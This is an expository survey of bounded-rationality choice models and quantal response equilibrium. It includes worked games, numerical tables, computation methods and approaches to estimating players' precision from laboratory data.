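Finding the best action within a limit on information seems harder than simply finding the best action. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) take this objection seriously in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. If an agent subtracts a penalty for thinking from each payoff and maximises the result, it faces a new maximisation problem that needs its own penalty for thinking, and so on without end.

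They answer that the agent tries to maximise the ordinary payoff rather than solving the constrained problem. It runs out of time or energy at a point it could not foresee and commits to whatever it has found. The result looks like a deliberate compromise between payoff and effort only to an outside observer. This defence is a large concession, because the constrained problem no longer describes what the agent is trying to do.

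A related objection is that the agent would need the payoff of every action to compute the sum in the denominator. Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, point out that an agent only has to produce a choice with the right probability, and describe a simple procedure for doing so:

1. Draw an action at random from the prior.
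2. Accept it for certain if its payoff reaches an aspiration level, set at the highest payoff available.
3. Otherwise accept it with probability exp((payoff − aspiration level)/T).
4. If it is rejected, start again.

With a prior of 0.2 and T = 1, the agent always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one with probability exp(−2), or 0.135. On each draw, it draws and accepts the better action with probability 0.2 and the worse one with probability 0.8 × 0.135 = 0.108. It therefore ends up choosing the better action with probability 0.2/0.308 = 0.65, as in the table, and needs 3.2 draws on average. At T = 4 it needs only 1.5. Ortega, Braun and colleagues ran a version of this procedure on a million options and found that the search effort depended on the precision and on how payoffs were spread, not on the number of options as such.

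The agent must, however, know the highest payoff in advance. Grau-Moya and colleagues offer a second procedure that compares each candidate only with the previous one, but it reaches the logit probabilities exactly only after infinitely many steps. If the agent has to stop early, its choice probabilities will be closer to its prior. If the agent in the example could make only one draw, and fell back on the prior after a rejection, it would choose the better action with probability 0.34 instead of 0.65. A modeller would then estimate T at 2.8, although the agent's acceptance rule uses a T of 1.

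### Measuring people against the bound

The theory implies a maximum expected payoff for any given amount of information processing, and experimenters can check how close people come to it. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, asked ten people to reach for one of four overlapping targets with the handle of a robotic arm. Once a target lit up, the subject had to start moving within a time limit and then had 300 milliseconds to finish the movement.

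The experimenters set the limit for starting at either 300 milliseconds or a shorter time, chosen for each person so that they missed it in about a fifth of training trials. The four targets were either equally likely, or one of the outer ones came up more often than the others. Each subject completed 500 trials in each of the six combinations. In separate blocks with a single known target, the experimenters measured how much each person's hand movements scattered when there was nothing to decide, and used this to calculate each person's best possible hit rate.

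With equally likely targets, subjects started moving after 154 milliseconds on average under the short limit and 202 under the long one. Their endpoints carried 1.42 and 1.56 bits of information, respectively, about which of the four targets had lit up, where two bits would identify the target perfectly. Subjects also hit the target less often under the short limit. Their average efficiency, the share they achieved of the possible improvement over performance without any information, was above 92 per cent.

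When one target was more likely, subjects hit about as often as before with only 1.01 and 1.09 bits. They did this by aiming more precisely at the frequent target and less precisely at the rare ones, as the theory predicts for people who adapt their prior. Their efficiency was lower, at about 86 per cent, perhaps because they had not fully adapted.

In this experiment, the experimenters had the same information under both time limits, yet the subjects' scatter changed. This is some evidence that the entropy in the formula describes at least some randomness in the subjects themselves, and not only the experimenters' uncertainty about them. The experiment is weaker evidence for the exponential formula itself, because a strategy can depart somewhat from the formula and still score close to the maximum. The result also may not extend to firms deciding whether to enter a market, since reaching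 for a target is among the most practised things people do and no one has tested firms over 500 trials of market entry.

### Luce's axiom and random utility

Luce derived the logit rule from the assumption that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, a property now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. His derivation uses neither entropy nor limits on thinking. Let w[a] = f[a]/f[r], where r is any reference option. By assumption, w[a] is the same on every menu that contains a and r, so f[a] is w[a] divided by the sum of the w's on the menu. Writing w[a] as exp(v[a]) gives the logit formula. But v is only a scale inferred from choices, so a modeller who wants it to equal profit divided by T has to assume that separately.

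McFadden's random utility models assume that the agent always picks the option with the highest value of U[a] + ε[a], where ε[a] is noise in either the agent's evaluation or what the modeller can observe. If the noise terms are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, so that each is below z with probability exp(−exp(−z/T)), then the difference between two of them has a logistic distribution. The agent therefore chooses option 1 over option 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(U[1] − U[2])/T)), which is the logit rule again.

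Here T measures the size of the noise, whose standard deviation is 1.28T. No other independent noise gives exactly the logit formula for menus of every size, and economists have no clear reason to expect this distribution. The choice of distribution often matters little in practice. In the example at T = 1, the better action has probability 0.88 under the logit formula and 0.86 under normal noise with the same standard deviation.

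### Rational inattention

Sims's theory of rational inattention describes an agent who doesn't know the payoffs and can use limited attention to learn about them. A firm hiring someone, for example, has to decide how long to interview each candidate and what to ask before it chooses. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) worked out what this implies when the agent chooses from a list of actions.

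The agent has beliefs about the possible states of the world, each of which gives a payoff to every action. It can observe any signal about the state, at a cost of λ per unit of expected reduction in the entropy of those beliefs. It then takes the action that has the highest expected payoff given the signal. An optimal agent never uses two different signals that lead to the same action, because telling them apart would add to the cost without changing what it does. Each action therefore corresponds to one signal, and the cost of information is λ times the relative entropy of the choice probabilities in a given state with respect to the average choice probabilities, averaged over states.

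For fixed average probabilities p[a], this is the problem that Ortega and Braun solve, once for each state. The solution is

$$f[a \mid v] = \frac{p[a]\,e^{v_a/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} p[a']\,e^{v_{a'}/\lambda}}$$

where v_a is the payoff of action a in state v, and λ does the work of T. The important difference is that the modeller cannot choose p[a] freely. It has to equal the average of f[a|v] over all states, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. If the agent's beliefs treat all the actions alike, every p[a] is the same and the plain logit rule follows.

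The result depends on measuring the cost of information by entropy. Matějka and McKay justify this by imagining that the agent learns by asking any yes-or-no questions it likes, each at the same cost, so the total cost is proportional to the expected number of questions. This describes searching a database reasonably well, but it is a less good description of how a firm learns about a foreign market if it can do so only by opening a branch there.

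### Units, stakes and what stays constant

Because T is in units of payoff, an estimate of 0.02 becomes 2 if a modeller measures profit rates in percentage points instead of fractions, though the firms' behaviour is the same. Estimates of T from two studies can be compared only when the payoffs are on a common scale. Some writers also measure information in bits instead of natural units, which multiplies T by 0.693.

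Raising the stakes, by contrast, makes the agent more likely to choose the better action. If the payoff difference in the example doubles from 2 to 4 while T stays at 1, the probability of choosing that action rises from 0.88 to 0.98. Matějka and McKay observe that multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect on behaviour as dividing the cost of information by that factor.

This assumes that the price of information is constant. Sims originally gave the agent a fixed capacity instead, and Matějka and McKay warn that the two versions give the same formula for a single decision but different predictions across decisions. For example, an agent with a minimum entropy of 0.365 in every decision would choose the better of two actions with probability 0.88 whether it was better by 4 or by 0.01, because T would adjust to the stakes. Only the sign of the payoff difference would matter,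 as in Nash equilibrium, and noisy choice was supposed to remove that feature.

The smooth curve in market models, where entry becomes steadily more likely as the profit rate rises, therefore requires the same T at every profit rate. A limit on the agent's average entropy over all profit rates would make T constant, because one constraint has one multiplier. The agent could then concentrate its attention on the decisions that matter most. The textbook derivation sets a separate minimum entropy at each profit rate, so T is constant only if the minimum happens to vary with the profit rate in just the right way.

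### The red bus and the blue bus

Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's axiom gives absurd results when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between a train and a blue bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. Under Luce's axiom, the ratio between train and blue bus has to stay at one to one, and the commuter doesn't care about colour, so the logit rule gives each option a probability of one third. It would be more sensible for the train to keep its half and each bus to have a quarter.

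Evans and Prokopenko suggest that prior beliefs avoid the problem. This needs qualifying. Under the rule with priors, the odds between two options are

$$\frac{f[a]}{f[b]} = \frac{p[a]}{p[b]}\,e^{(U[a]-U[b])/T}$$

and no third option appears in the formula. As long as the ratio p[a]/p[b] stays the same when the menu grows, so do the odds. A prior of 0.5 on the train and 0.25 on each bus does give the sensible answer, but the modeller had to double the prior odds of train against blue bus to get it. Ortega and Braun are more careful. They say that a new menu might change the prior and might also change T. In the case of the buses, a change in T wouldn't help, because the payoffs are equal and the commuter follows the prior at any T.

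Under rational inattention, the agent recomputes the prior for each menu. In Matějka and McKay's example, a bus has a payoff of 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal probability, and the train always has a payoff of 0.5. With λ = 0.4 and only one bus, the agent takes the bus with probability 0.78 when it is fast and 0.22 when it is slow, so the train gets half the trips. If a second bus always runs at the same speed as the first, the agent treats the two as one option and the train still gets half the trips. A fixed prior of one third on each option would have cut the train's share to 0.38.

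If the speeds of the two buses are independent, the second bus is a distinct option, and the agent takes one of the buses 85 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if it had full information. Because attention takes effort, the agent concentrates on finding the better bus and largely neglects the train.

Under rational inattention, adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which is impossible in any random utility model. Suppose a risky action is better than a safe one only in some unlikely state. The agent may always take the safe action without investigating. Now add a third action that brings a large gain in the likely state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one. It becomes worth finding out which state holds, and an agent that discovers the unlikely state does best to take the risky action it used to ignore. An experimenter who observed this could rule out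 random utility, and with it the logit rule with a fixed prior.

The problem appears when a modeller adds a third action or divides an existing one, so it does not arise in a model with only two actions, such as entering and leaving a market. If buying and selling are equally attractive and the modeller splits "sell" into "sell this morning" and "sell this afternoon", a uniform prior over the new list raises the total probability of selling from a half to two thirds. The modeller can avoid this by splitting the old prior on selling between the two new actions, as long as they are versions of the same action.

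## Quantal response equilibrium: setting up and solving a game

The logit rule describes a single agent whose payoffs are given. In a game, each player's payoffs depend on the choices of the other players, who also choose noisily. A modeller therefore has to find choice probabilities for all the players at once.

### The definition

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, worked with games in which all the players choose at the same time. Let σ be a list of mixed strategies, one per player, and let π_ij(σ) be the expected payoff to player i of action j when the others play according to σ. A quantal response function P_i turns player i's list of expected payoffs into choice probabilities. A quantal response equilibrium is a σ* that satisfies

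$$\sigma^*_{ij} = P_{ij}\big(\pi_i(\sigma^*)\big) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } j$$

The σ* on the right is what the players expect, and the σ* on the left is what they do. It is called a fixed point because the response functions return it unchanged. The players make errors when they choose, but each knows exactly how often the others will err. This strong assumption is more plausible for people who have played a game many times than for strangers who meet once.

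With the logit rule, each player has a precision λ_i and the condition becomes

$$\sigma_{ij} = \frac{e^{\lambda_i \pi_{ij}(\sigma)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda_i \pi_{ik}(\sigma)}}$$

Other response functions are possible. In 2005 Goeree and colleagues proposed four requirements for a "regular" one: every action has a positive probability, the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises, and an action with a higher payoff is always more likely than one with a lower payoff.

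Every finite game has at least one QRE. The proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself has a fixed point. The lists of mixed strategies, one for each player, form such a set, and quantal responses are continuous. Best responses can be discontinuous, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

If the noise represents circumstances that only the player can see, rather than mistakes, the QRE is an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information.

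### One entropy problem for each player

David Wolpert, Michael Harré and their co-authors derive the logit version by maximum entropy in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*. They start with one player and replace all the others with a random device whose probabilities are known. They then hold the player's expected payoff at some value below the maximum and maximise the entropy of its mixed strategy, which gives the logit rule, as in the previous section.

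The derivation then returns to human opponents. In standard utility theory a player cares only about expected utility, so it should respond to a set of probabilities in the same way whether a machine or a person produces them. Applying the argument to every player gives one logit equation per player, and all the equations must hold simultaneously. Each player has a separate payoff constraint and therefore its own temperature, whereas a gas has only one.

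With two actions, the expected payoff alone determines the mixture, so maximising entropy adds nothing to the derivation. When the payoffs are 2 and 0, as in the previous section's example, only one mixture earns 1.762 on average. Any two-action mixture that favours the better action is a logit choice at some precision, so the logit formula restricts behaviour only with three or more actions, or when the modeller keeps the precision the same across players or games. The derivation also takes a player's expected payoff as known. In practice, modellers fix the precision and calculate the payoff from it, which further assumes that precision stays the same when the game changes.

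### A game worked in full

Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell shows Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let q be the probability of Up and p the probability of Left. Up is worth 9p to Row and Down is worth 1 − p, a difference of 10p − 1. Left is worth 1 − q to Column and Right is worth q, a difference of 1 − 2q. The Nash equilibrium makes both differences zero, at q = 0.5 and p = 0.1. The logit equilibrium at a common precision λ solves

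$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(10p-1)}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(1-2q)}}$$

We can check a solution at λ = 1 by starting with q = 0.894. Column's difference in expected payoffs is then −0.787, so p = 0.313. At that p, Row's difference is 2.13, which gives q = 0.894 again. The table shows solutions for other values of λ.

| Precision | Up | Left | Row's expected payoff | Column's expected payoff |
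|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 3.22 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 1.59 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Both players earn more at a precision of 1 than in the Nash equilibrium. Row gains because Column still plays Left nearly a third of the time, and Column gains because Row plays Up so often that Right usually wins.

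### Why Row's own payoff matters

In the Nash equilibrium, Row has to make Column indifferent between Left and Right, and only Column's payoffs determine which mixture does that. If Row's payoff of 9 were 4 instead, Row would still play Up half the time, and only Column's mixture would change, with the probability of Left rising from 0.1 to 0.2. This is odd, since most people would expect Row to play Up more often for a larger payoff.

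In a QRE the players do not have to be indifferent. Row's choice probabilities depend directly on the difference between its own payoffs, so a larger prize makes Row more likely to choose Up. At a precision of 1, raising the prize from 4 to 9 raises the probability of Up from 0.72 to 0.89 and lowers the probability of Left from 0.39 to 0.31. Goeree and colleagues prove, for a closely related game, that the probabilities move in these directions under any regular response function. They also show that the equilibrium is unique. Row's probability of Up rises with p, while Column's probability of Left falls as q rises, so the two curves can cross only once.

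A modeller can put bounds on the answer without the logit formula. If q, the probability of Up, were below 0.5, Column would favour Left and p would be above 0.5. Up would then be much the better choice for Row, so q would have to be above 0.5, a contradiction. So q must exceed 0.5, which puts p below 0.5. Row favours Up only if p exceeds 0.1, so p must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Every regular QRE of this game lies in this region, which covers a fifth of all possible combinations of q and p.

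As precision increases, the equilibrium probability of Up rises from 0.5 to a peak of 0.90 near a precision of 1.15, then falls. At low precision Column plays close to 50/50, which makes Up better for Row by almost 4. Row responds to this large difference at a much lower precision than Column responds to its own small one. At higher precision Column plays Left less often, and Row's advantage from playing Up shrinks.

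As λ grows, q returns to 0.5 slowly. Near the Nash equilibrium, Column plays Right about nine times as often as Left. The logit rule gives odds of nine to one only if λ(2q − 1) equals ln 9, or about 2.2, so q is approximately 0.5 + 1.1/λ. This is 0.61 at a precision of 10 and 0.51 at 100.

### Computing a solution

The obvious method is to guess the probabilities, calculate the responses, feed them back in and repeat. Starting from Up = 0.5 at a precision of 1, with the players updating in turn, the probability of Up goes to 0.98, 0.85 and 0.91, and eventually settles at 0.89. At a precision of 10 the procedure never settles. When Row plays Up, Column plays Right, which leads Row to play Down, then Column to play Left, then Row to play Up again, with every probability close to zero or one. In this game the cycling starts at a precision of about 1.7.

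The equilibrium still exists at 10, but the procedure overshoots it. Moving only 2 per cent of the way towards each new response fixes the problem here, but the right fraction varies with the game and the precision. Some researchers also interpret the iteration as a model of how players adjust. *Stability of mixed-strategy-based iterative logit quantal response dynamics in game theory* takes this view and classifies quantal response equilibria as stable or unstable. On that interpretation, cycling in the iteration predicts that the players' strategies will cycle too.

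A spreadsheet is enough to solve a game with two players and two actions each. One column lists values of q from 0 to 1, and another contains Row's response to Column's response to each q. An equilibrium occurs wherever the two columns are equal, so a fine enough grid finds all of them.

Larger games need a different method. At a precision of zero, the only equilibrium is for every player to choose uniformly among their actions. As precision rises from zero, the equilibrium moves along a continuous curve called the principal branch, which a program can follow. The free game theory package Gambit repeatedly differentiates the equilibrium equations to predict the next point on the curve, then corrects the prediction with Newton's method. According to Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria* tutorial, it measures each step by distance along the curve rather than by change in precision. This matters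 because the curve can temporarily bend back towards lower precision. Gambit stops when no player could gain more than a small fraction of the game's payoff range by switching action.

In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) says of people who iterate separately at each precision, "These are wrong; do not listen to them!" When a game has several equilibria, separate searches can land on different ones, so the resulting path combines points from different equilibria. He estimated that fitting QRE by tracing was practical for games with up to about 100 strategies in total.

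### Which Nash equilibrium the path reaches

As precision grows, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, though not every Nash equilibrium is the limit of a sequence of logit equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games the principal branch leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium, so the model can also be used to choose among them.

Consider a game in which two players each decide whether to join a project or work alone. Working alone always pays 3. Joining pays 4 if the other player joins and 0 otherwise. Both joining is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both working alone. (There is also a mixed one, in which each joins with probability 0.75.) In a symmetric logit equilibrium, the probability p of joining satisfies

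$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(4p-3)}}$$

At zero precision, p is 0.5. Joining then pays 2 on average and working alone pays 3, so p falls along the path as precision rises. It reaches 0.06 at a precision of 1 and approaches zero as precision increases further, although both players would earn more if both joined.

Working alone is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game like this one means it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* shows that the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium for a wide class of response functions. The branch selects this equilibrium because it starts at uniform play. That starting point may be reasonable for people new to a game, but it is less reasonable for partners who already trust each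 other.

### Jumps and hysteresis

The joining game has one equilibrium, with p near zero, when precision is below 3.59, and three when it is above. At a precision of 5, the three are p = 0.99, p = 0.83 and p close to zero. Tracing from zero would never find the first two, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that the model cannot explain players who cooperate.

Suppose that two players with a precision of 5 are cooperating, and the government gradually introduces a tax on all payoffs. If their precision per unit of after-tax income stays the same, a 30 per cent tax has the same effect on behaviour as lowering the precision to 3.5. The probability of joining falls to 0.93 when the tax reaches 28 per cent. Just above that rate, the cooperative equilibrium disappears and the probability drops almost to zero. When the government abolishes the tax, the players keep working alone, because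 that is also an equilibrium at a precision of 5. Their expected payoff is now 3.00, down from 3.96 before the tax, although the rules are the same. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

Wolpert and his co-authors study the same effects in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The game has one equilibrium or three, depending on the players' precisions. They warn that a society close to the boundary between these two cases might be wise to move away from it, even at some loss, because a small disturbance could push it across and restoring the old conditions would not reverse the change.

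They also find that hysteresis can help the players. In a version with the signs of the payoffs reversed, a player can benefit from being less precise, or from paying a higher tax, because of how the other player reacts. Raising both players' tax rates and then returning them to their original levels can move the players to a better equilibrium, with both gaining at every step. When the players set their own rates independently, they always did worse than under bargaining or under a regulator who maximised the sum of their payoffs. Bargaining beat the regulator only when future payoffs were heavily discounted.

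All of these results assume that, after each small change, players move to the nearest equilibrium if there is one. The definition of QRE does not imply this. A tax authority would also have to know the payoffs and precisions well enough to locate the edges, which would be difficult outside a two-by-two game.

### Games played in sequence

For games in which players move in turn, McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, treat each decision point as if a separate agent controlled it. This agent responds noisily to expected payoffs and takes into account that later choices, including the same player's, will also be noisy. McKelvey and Palfrey call the solution agent quantal response equilibrium.

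In a two-move centipede game, player A can take 4 and leave 1 for B, or pass. B can then take 8 and leave 2 for A, or pass, in which case A gets 16 and B gets 4. If both players were perfectly rational, A would take the 4, because B would respond to a pass by taking the 8. In a quantal response equilibrium with a precision of 0.3, B passes by mistake with probability 0.23. Passing is then worth 5.2 to A on average, more than the 4 from taking, and A passes with probability 0.59. A's passing is mostly a sensible response to B's errors, though an observer could easily mistake it for generosity.

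The predicted probabilities depend on how the game divides a choice into steps. If a player picks among three equally good options in one step, each has probability one third. If the player first decides whether to take option 1 and only then chooses between 2 and 3, the probabilities are a half, a quarter and a quarter. McKelvey and Palfrey regard this as an advantage, since some experiments have found that people respond to such differences. But a modeller who doesn't know how players break up a decision must assume a sequence and justify it. For any game in tree form, Gambit computes the agent version of QRE by default and applies QRE to complete plans of action only on request.

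Using complete plans takes a lot of computation, since a player with 20 decision points and two actions at each may have over a million plans. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, avoids listing them by working with the player's sequences of actions, of which there are only 41 in this case. The method sets precision equal to (1 − t)/t and traces the equilibrium as t falls from 1 to 0, so a finite path covers every precision from zero to infinity and ends at a Nash equilibrium.

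### Media outlets competing for an audience

*How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2025) applies QRE to a game too large to solve by hand. Two players, left and right, each control five news sources with fixed political positions. In every news cycle, each source publishes either facts or misinformation to a simulated population of 500 people, who also influence one another. Misinformation attracts attention immediately but lowers the source's credibility, which reduces its influence over sceptical people later. Each player wants to pull opinion towards its own side, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

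The researchers limit the relative entropy between each player's strategy and a reference strategy, as in the model of an agent with a prior belief. The full game was too complex to solve exactly, so they approximated its solution numerically. They then simplified the game by letting each player pick one of nine ready-made strategies to use throughout, and estimated the payoffs with 500 simulations.

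With a uniform reference, the simplified game is an ordinary logit QRE, which is unique because the game is zero-sum. (The published formula omits the minus sign needed in the minimising player's exponent.) They solve it by the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step, recomputes the incentives there, and uses them for the real step. This damps the cycling that can keep simple iteration from converging.

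In equilibrium, sources at the political extremes publish most of the misinformation, and those near the centre keep their credibility. The researchers compare this with Ad Fontes Media's ratings of 223 real news sources, which show a similar pattern. They also find an arms race, in which a player's best reply to more misinformation is to publish more of its own. Higher precision makes strategies more extreme and opinion more polarised. When the players differ in precision, the more precise one uses more misinformation.

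The resemblance to real ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the attention gained from misinformation and the penalty for lost credibility. When the penalty is large enough, the pattern reverses, and extreme sources protect their credibility while centrist ones spread misinformation. The reference strategy also matters. A player with zero precision publishes truth and falsehood equally often, whereas a careless real newsroom presumably prints mostly true stories. The researchers acknowledge this. A mostly factual reference would change what "less rational" means in the model, and might change the finding that rationality increases misinformation.

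### Players who are also averse to risk

No known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every two-player game, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. Adding noise to the players' choices makes the problem easier, but the amount needed depends on the payoffs. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, show that adding risk aversion removes this dependence. They want a solution that interacting learning algorithms can reach.

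In their model, each player is unsure of its opponent's mixed strategy and imagines an adversary who shifts the opponent's probabilities in the direction worst for the player. The adversary incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the shift and is smaller for a more risk-averse player. One penalty they allow is relative entropy divided by τ, where τ is the player's degree of risk aversion.

In the worked game, suppose Column plays Left with probability 0.31, and Row has temperature T = 1 and τ = 1. Suppose also that Row evaluates each action separately, and that the penalty for shifting Column's strategy is the relative entropy of the true strategy with respect to the shifted one. When Row considers Up, the adversary cuts the probability of Left to 0.03. Including the penalty, the value of Up falls from 2.82 to 0.77, while that of Down falls only from 0.69 to 0.56. Row would then choose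 Up with probability 0.55 instead of 0.89.

The main theorem covers a version in which players evaluate their whole mixed strategy at once. For two logit players with this penalty, the condition works out to

$$T_1\, T_2\, \tau_1\, \tau_2 \ge 1$$

Players who are noisy enough, or risk-averse enough, have an equilibrium that is quick to compute. The condition for this does not involve the payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving both temperatures and doubling both degrees of risk aversion, which leaves their product unchanged.

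Players can find an equilibrium through no-regret learning, in which they keep adjusting until no fixed strategy would have done noticeably better in hindsight. Play may keep cycling, but its average approaches an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium, so two groups of learners could reach different ones. The same approach extends to games with several stages and changing conditions.

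Mazumdar and colleagues also found parameters that meet their condition and reproduce average play to within 1 per cent in 13 games from laboratory experiments, so the condition does not exclude realistic behaviour. However, this close fit is a weak test of the theory, because the model has up to four parameters (a temperature and a degree of risk aversion for each player) to match two choice frequencies per game.

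## Fitting quantal response equilibrium to play and testing it

The precision λ in a logit equilibrium is a free parameter, so an analyst must estimate it from how often players chose each action. This is fairly easy, but it is harder to tell whether a close fit supports the theory, because a flexible enough model will fit almost any data.

### Two ways to estimate precision

Suppose that players in role i chose action j a total of n_ij times, and that σ_ij(λ) is the probability of this choice in the logit equilibrium at precision λ. The log-likelihood of the data is

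$$\ln L(\lambda) = \sum_{i,j} n_{ij} \ln \sigma_{ij}(\lambda)$$

and the estimate is the λ that makes it largest. A program can trace the equilibrium path upwards from zero precision and record where the likelihood peaks. Every action has a positive probability at any finite λ, so no data set is impossible under the model. Under a Nash equilibrium, a single unexpected choice can be.

*Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) compares this method, the equilibrium correspondence approach, with a shortcut that Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu introduced in 2005. The shortcut, called the empirical payoff approach, avoids solving for an equilibrium. In a QRE the players' beliefs about each other are correct, so the observed frequencies of their actions are also estimates of those beliefs. The analyst can therefore calculate what each action would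 have earned against the opponents' observed play, treat these payoffs as fixed, and find the λ whose logit responses best match the choices.

Bland and Turocy prove that the shortcut's fitted strategies earn exactly the total payoff that the players earned against observed play, and have the highest entropy of any strategies that earn at least that much. This is the maximum entropy problem from earlier, in which an observer knows only an agent's average payoff. If the players did worse than random choice would have, the estimate of λ is zero.

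The two approaches agree when the observed frequencies lie exactly on the equilibrium path. Real frequencies seldom do, and the two estimates can then differ widely. In a game that Jack Ochs ran for 52 periods, Row earns 4 at Up and Left and 1 at Down and Right, and Column earns 1 in the other two cells. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability 0.5 and Column plays Left with probability 0.2. McKelvey and Palfrey split the data into four blocks to see how precision changed with experience, and Bland and Turocy reproduced their estimates and added those from the shortcut. Each pair of numbers below gives the percentage of Up and then of Left.

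| Periods | Observed | Equilibrium fit | λ | Empirical payoff fit | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7, 36.6 | 61.5, 38.3 | 1.86 | 55.7, 48.5 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3, 39.3 | 61.0, 40.5 | 1.57 | 60.1, 43.9 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0, 30.2 | 61.4, 30.1 | 3.31 | 61.7, 38.3 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5, 28.5 | 50.0, 20.0 | ∞ | 50.0, 50.0 | 0 |

(McKelvey and Palfrey rescaled the payoffs so that each player's largest was 1.1141, and λ is in those units.)

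The equilibrium approach's precision estimates dip and then rise, which roughly fits the idea that players improve with practice. The infinite estimate at the end deserves less weight because it comes from only four periods, and in those periods Row chose Up less than half the time. No logit equilibrium of this game allows that, so the best-fitting point is the Nash equilibrium at the end of the path.

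For the same four periods, the shortcut gives λ = 0, which means pure guessing. Against Column's observed play, Up was worth 0.12 more than Down, but Row chose it only 45.5 per cent of the time. Against Row's, Left was worth 0.10 more than Right, but Column chose it only 28.5 per cent of the time. Both players chose the slightly worse action more often, so no positive λ improves the fit. Bland and Turocy show that this can happen however close play is to a mixed equilibrium, because payoff differences there are so small that sampling noise can reverse their signs.

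### Auctions, and what the shortcut costs

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) designed an auction experiment in which Nash equilibrium and noisy choice make different predictions. Two bidders compete for an object, and each knows only their own value for it, which is equally likely to be any of six numbers. They bid whole numbers from 0 to 6. The higher bidder wins and pays what they bid, and a coin toss settles ties. The values are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11 in one treatment and 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12 in the other. The Nash equilibrium bids are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in both.

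The treatments differ in how much a bidder loses by bidding too high or too low. Against an opponent who bids according to the Nash equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 6 in the low treatment expects 1.75 from bidding 3, 1.67 from bidding 2 and 1.50 from bidding 4. A bidder with a value of 7 in the high treatment expects 2.33 from bidding 3, 2.08 from bidding 2 and 2.25 from bidding 4. Overbidding by 1 therefore costs three times as much as underbidding by 1 in the low treatment, but only a third as much in the high treatment. Noisy bidders should bid more, relative to the Nash prediction, when values are high.

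Noise alone does not explain why people in experiments like this one usually bid above the Nash equilibrium, because logit equilibrium approaches it from below as precision rises. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, like many others, therefore added risk aversion, which makes a bidder willing to pay more for a better chance of winning. Bland and Turocy point out that precision, λ, is measured per unit of utility, so changing the curvature of the utility function also changes what λ means.

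They also used this auction to test the estimation methods on artificial data. For each of several known precisions, they simulated 200 samples from the logit equilibrium, with 40 bids for each value. When the true λ was 16, the equilibrium approach gave median estimates of 16.1 with low values and 16.2 with high values, while the shortcut gave 12.9 and 15.0. An analyst using the shortcut could conclude that bidders are less precise when values are low, although the simulated bidders were equally precise in both treatments. At a true λ of 2, the shortcut's estimates were only about 3 per cent too low. In some other games, the shortcut overestimates precision.

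The main argument for the shortcut is speed, which Bland and Turocy think is rarely a good reason to use it in two-player games. Their code traces an auction with 50 values and 100 bids per player in about 20 minutes. With more players the number of combinations grows quickly, and they suggest approximating the game by a set of two-player games. In *Application*, Bland says he used the shortcut in an earlier study, and warns that it can fit a very different curve from the actual equilibrium. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a simulation method that also works when a game has several equilibria.

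### Games played once

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt had 50 students play three versions of matching pennies once each, with 25 in each role. In one version, Row earned 80 cents and Column 40 when the outcome was Top and Left or Bottom and Right. Otherwise Row earned 40 and Column 80. The other two versions changed only Row's payoff at Top and Left, to 320 cents in one and 44 in the other.

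| Row's payoff at Top, Left | Top: Nash | Top: observed | Left: Nash | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| 320 cents | 50 | 96 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 44 cents | 50 | 8 | 91 | 80 |

Column's choices are fairly close to the Nash prediction in every version. Row's are close only when the payoffs are symmetric, and Goeree and Holt conclude that the Nash prediction seems to work in that case by coincidence.

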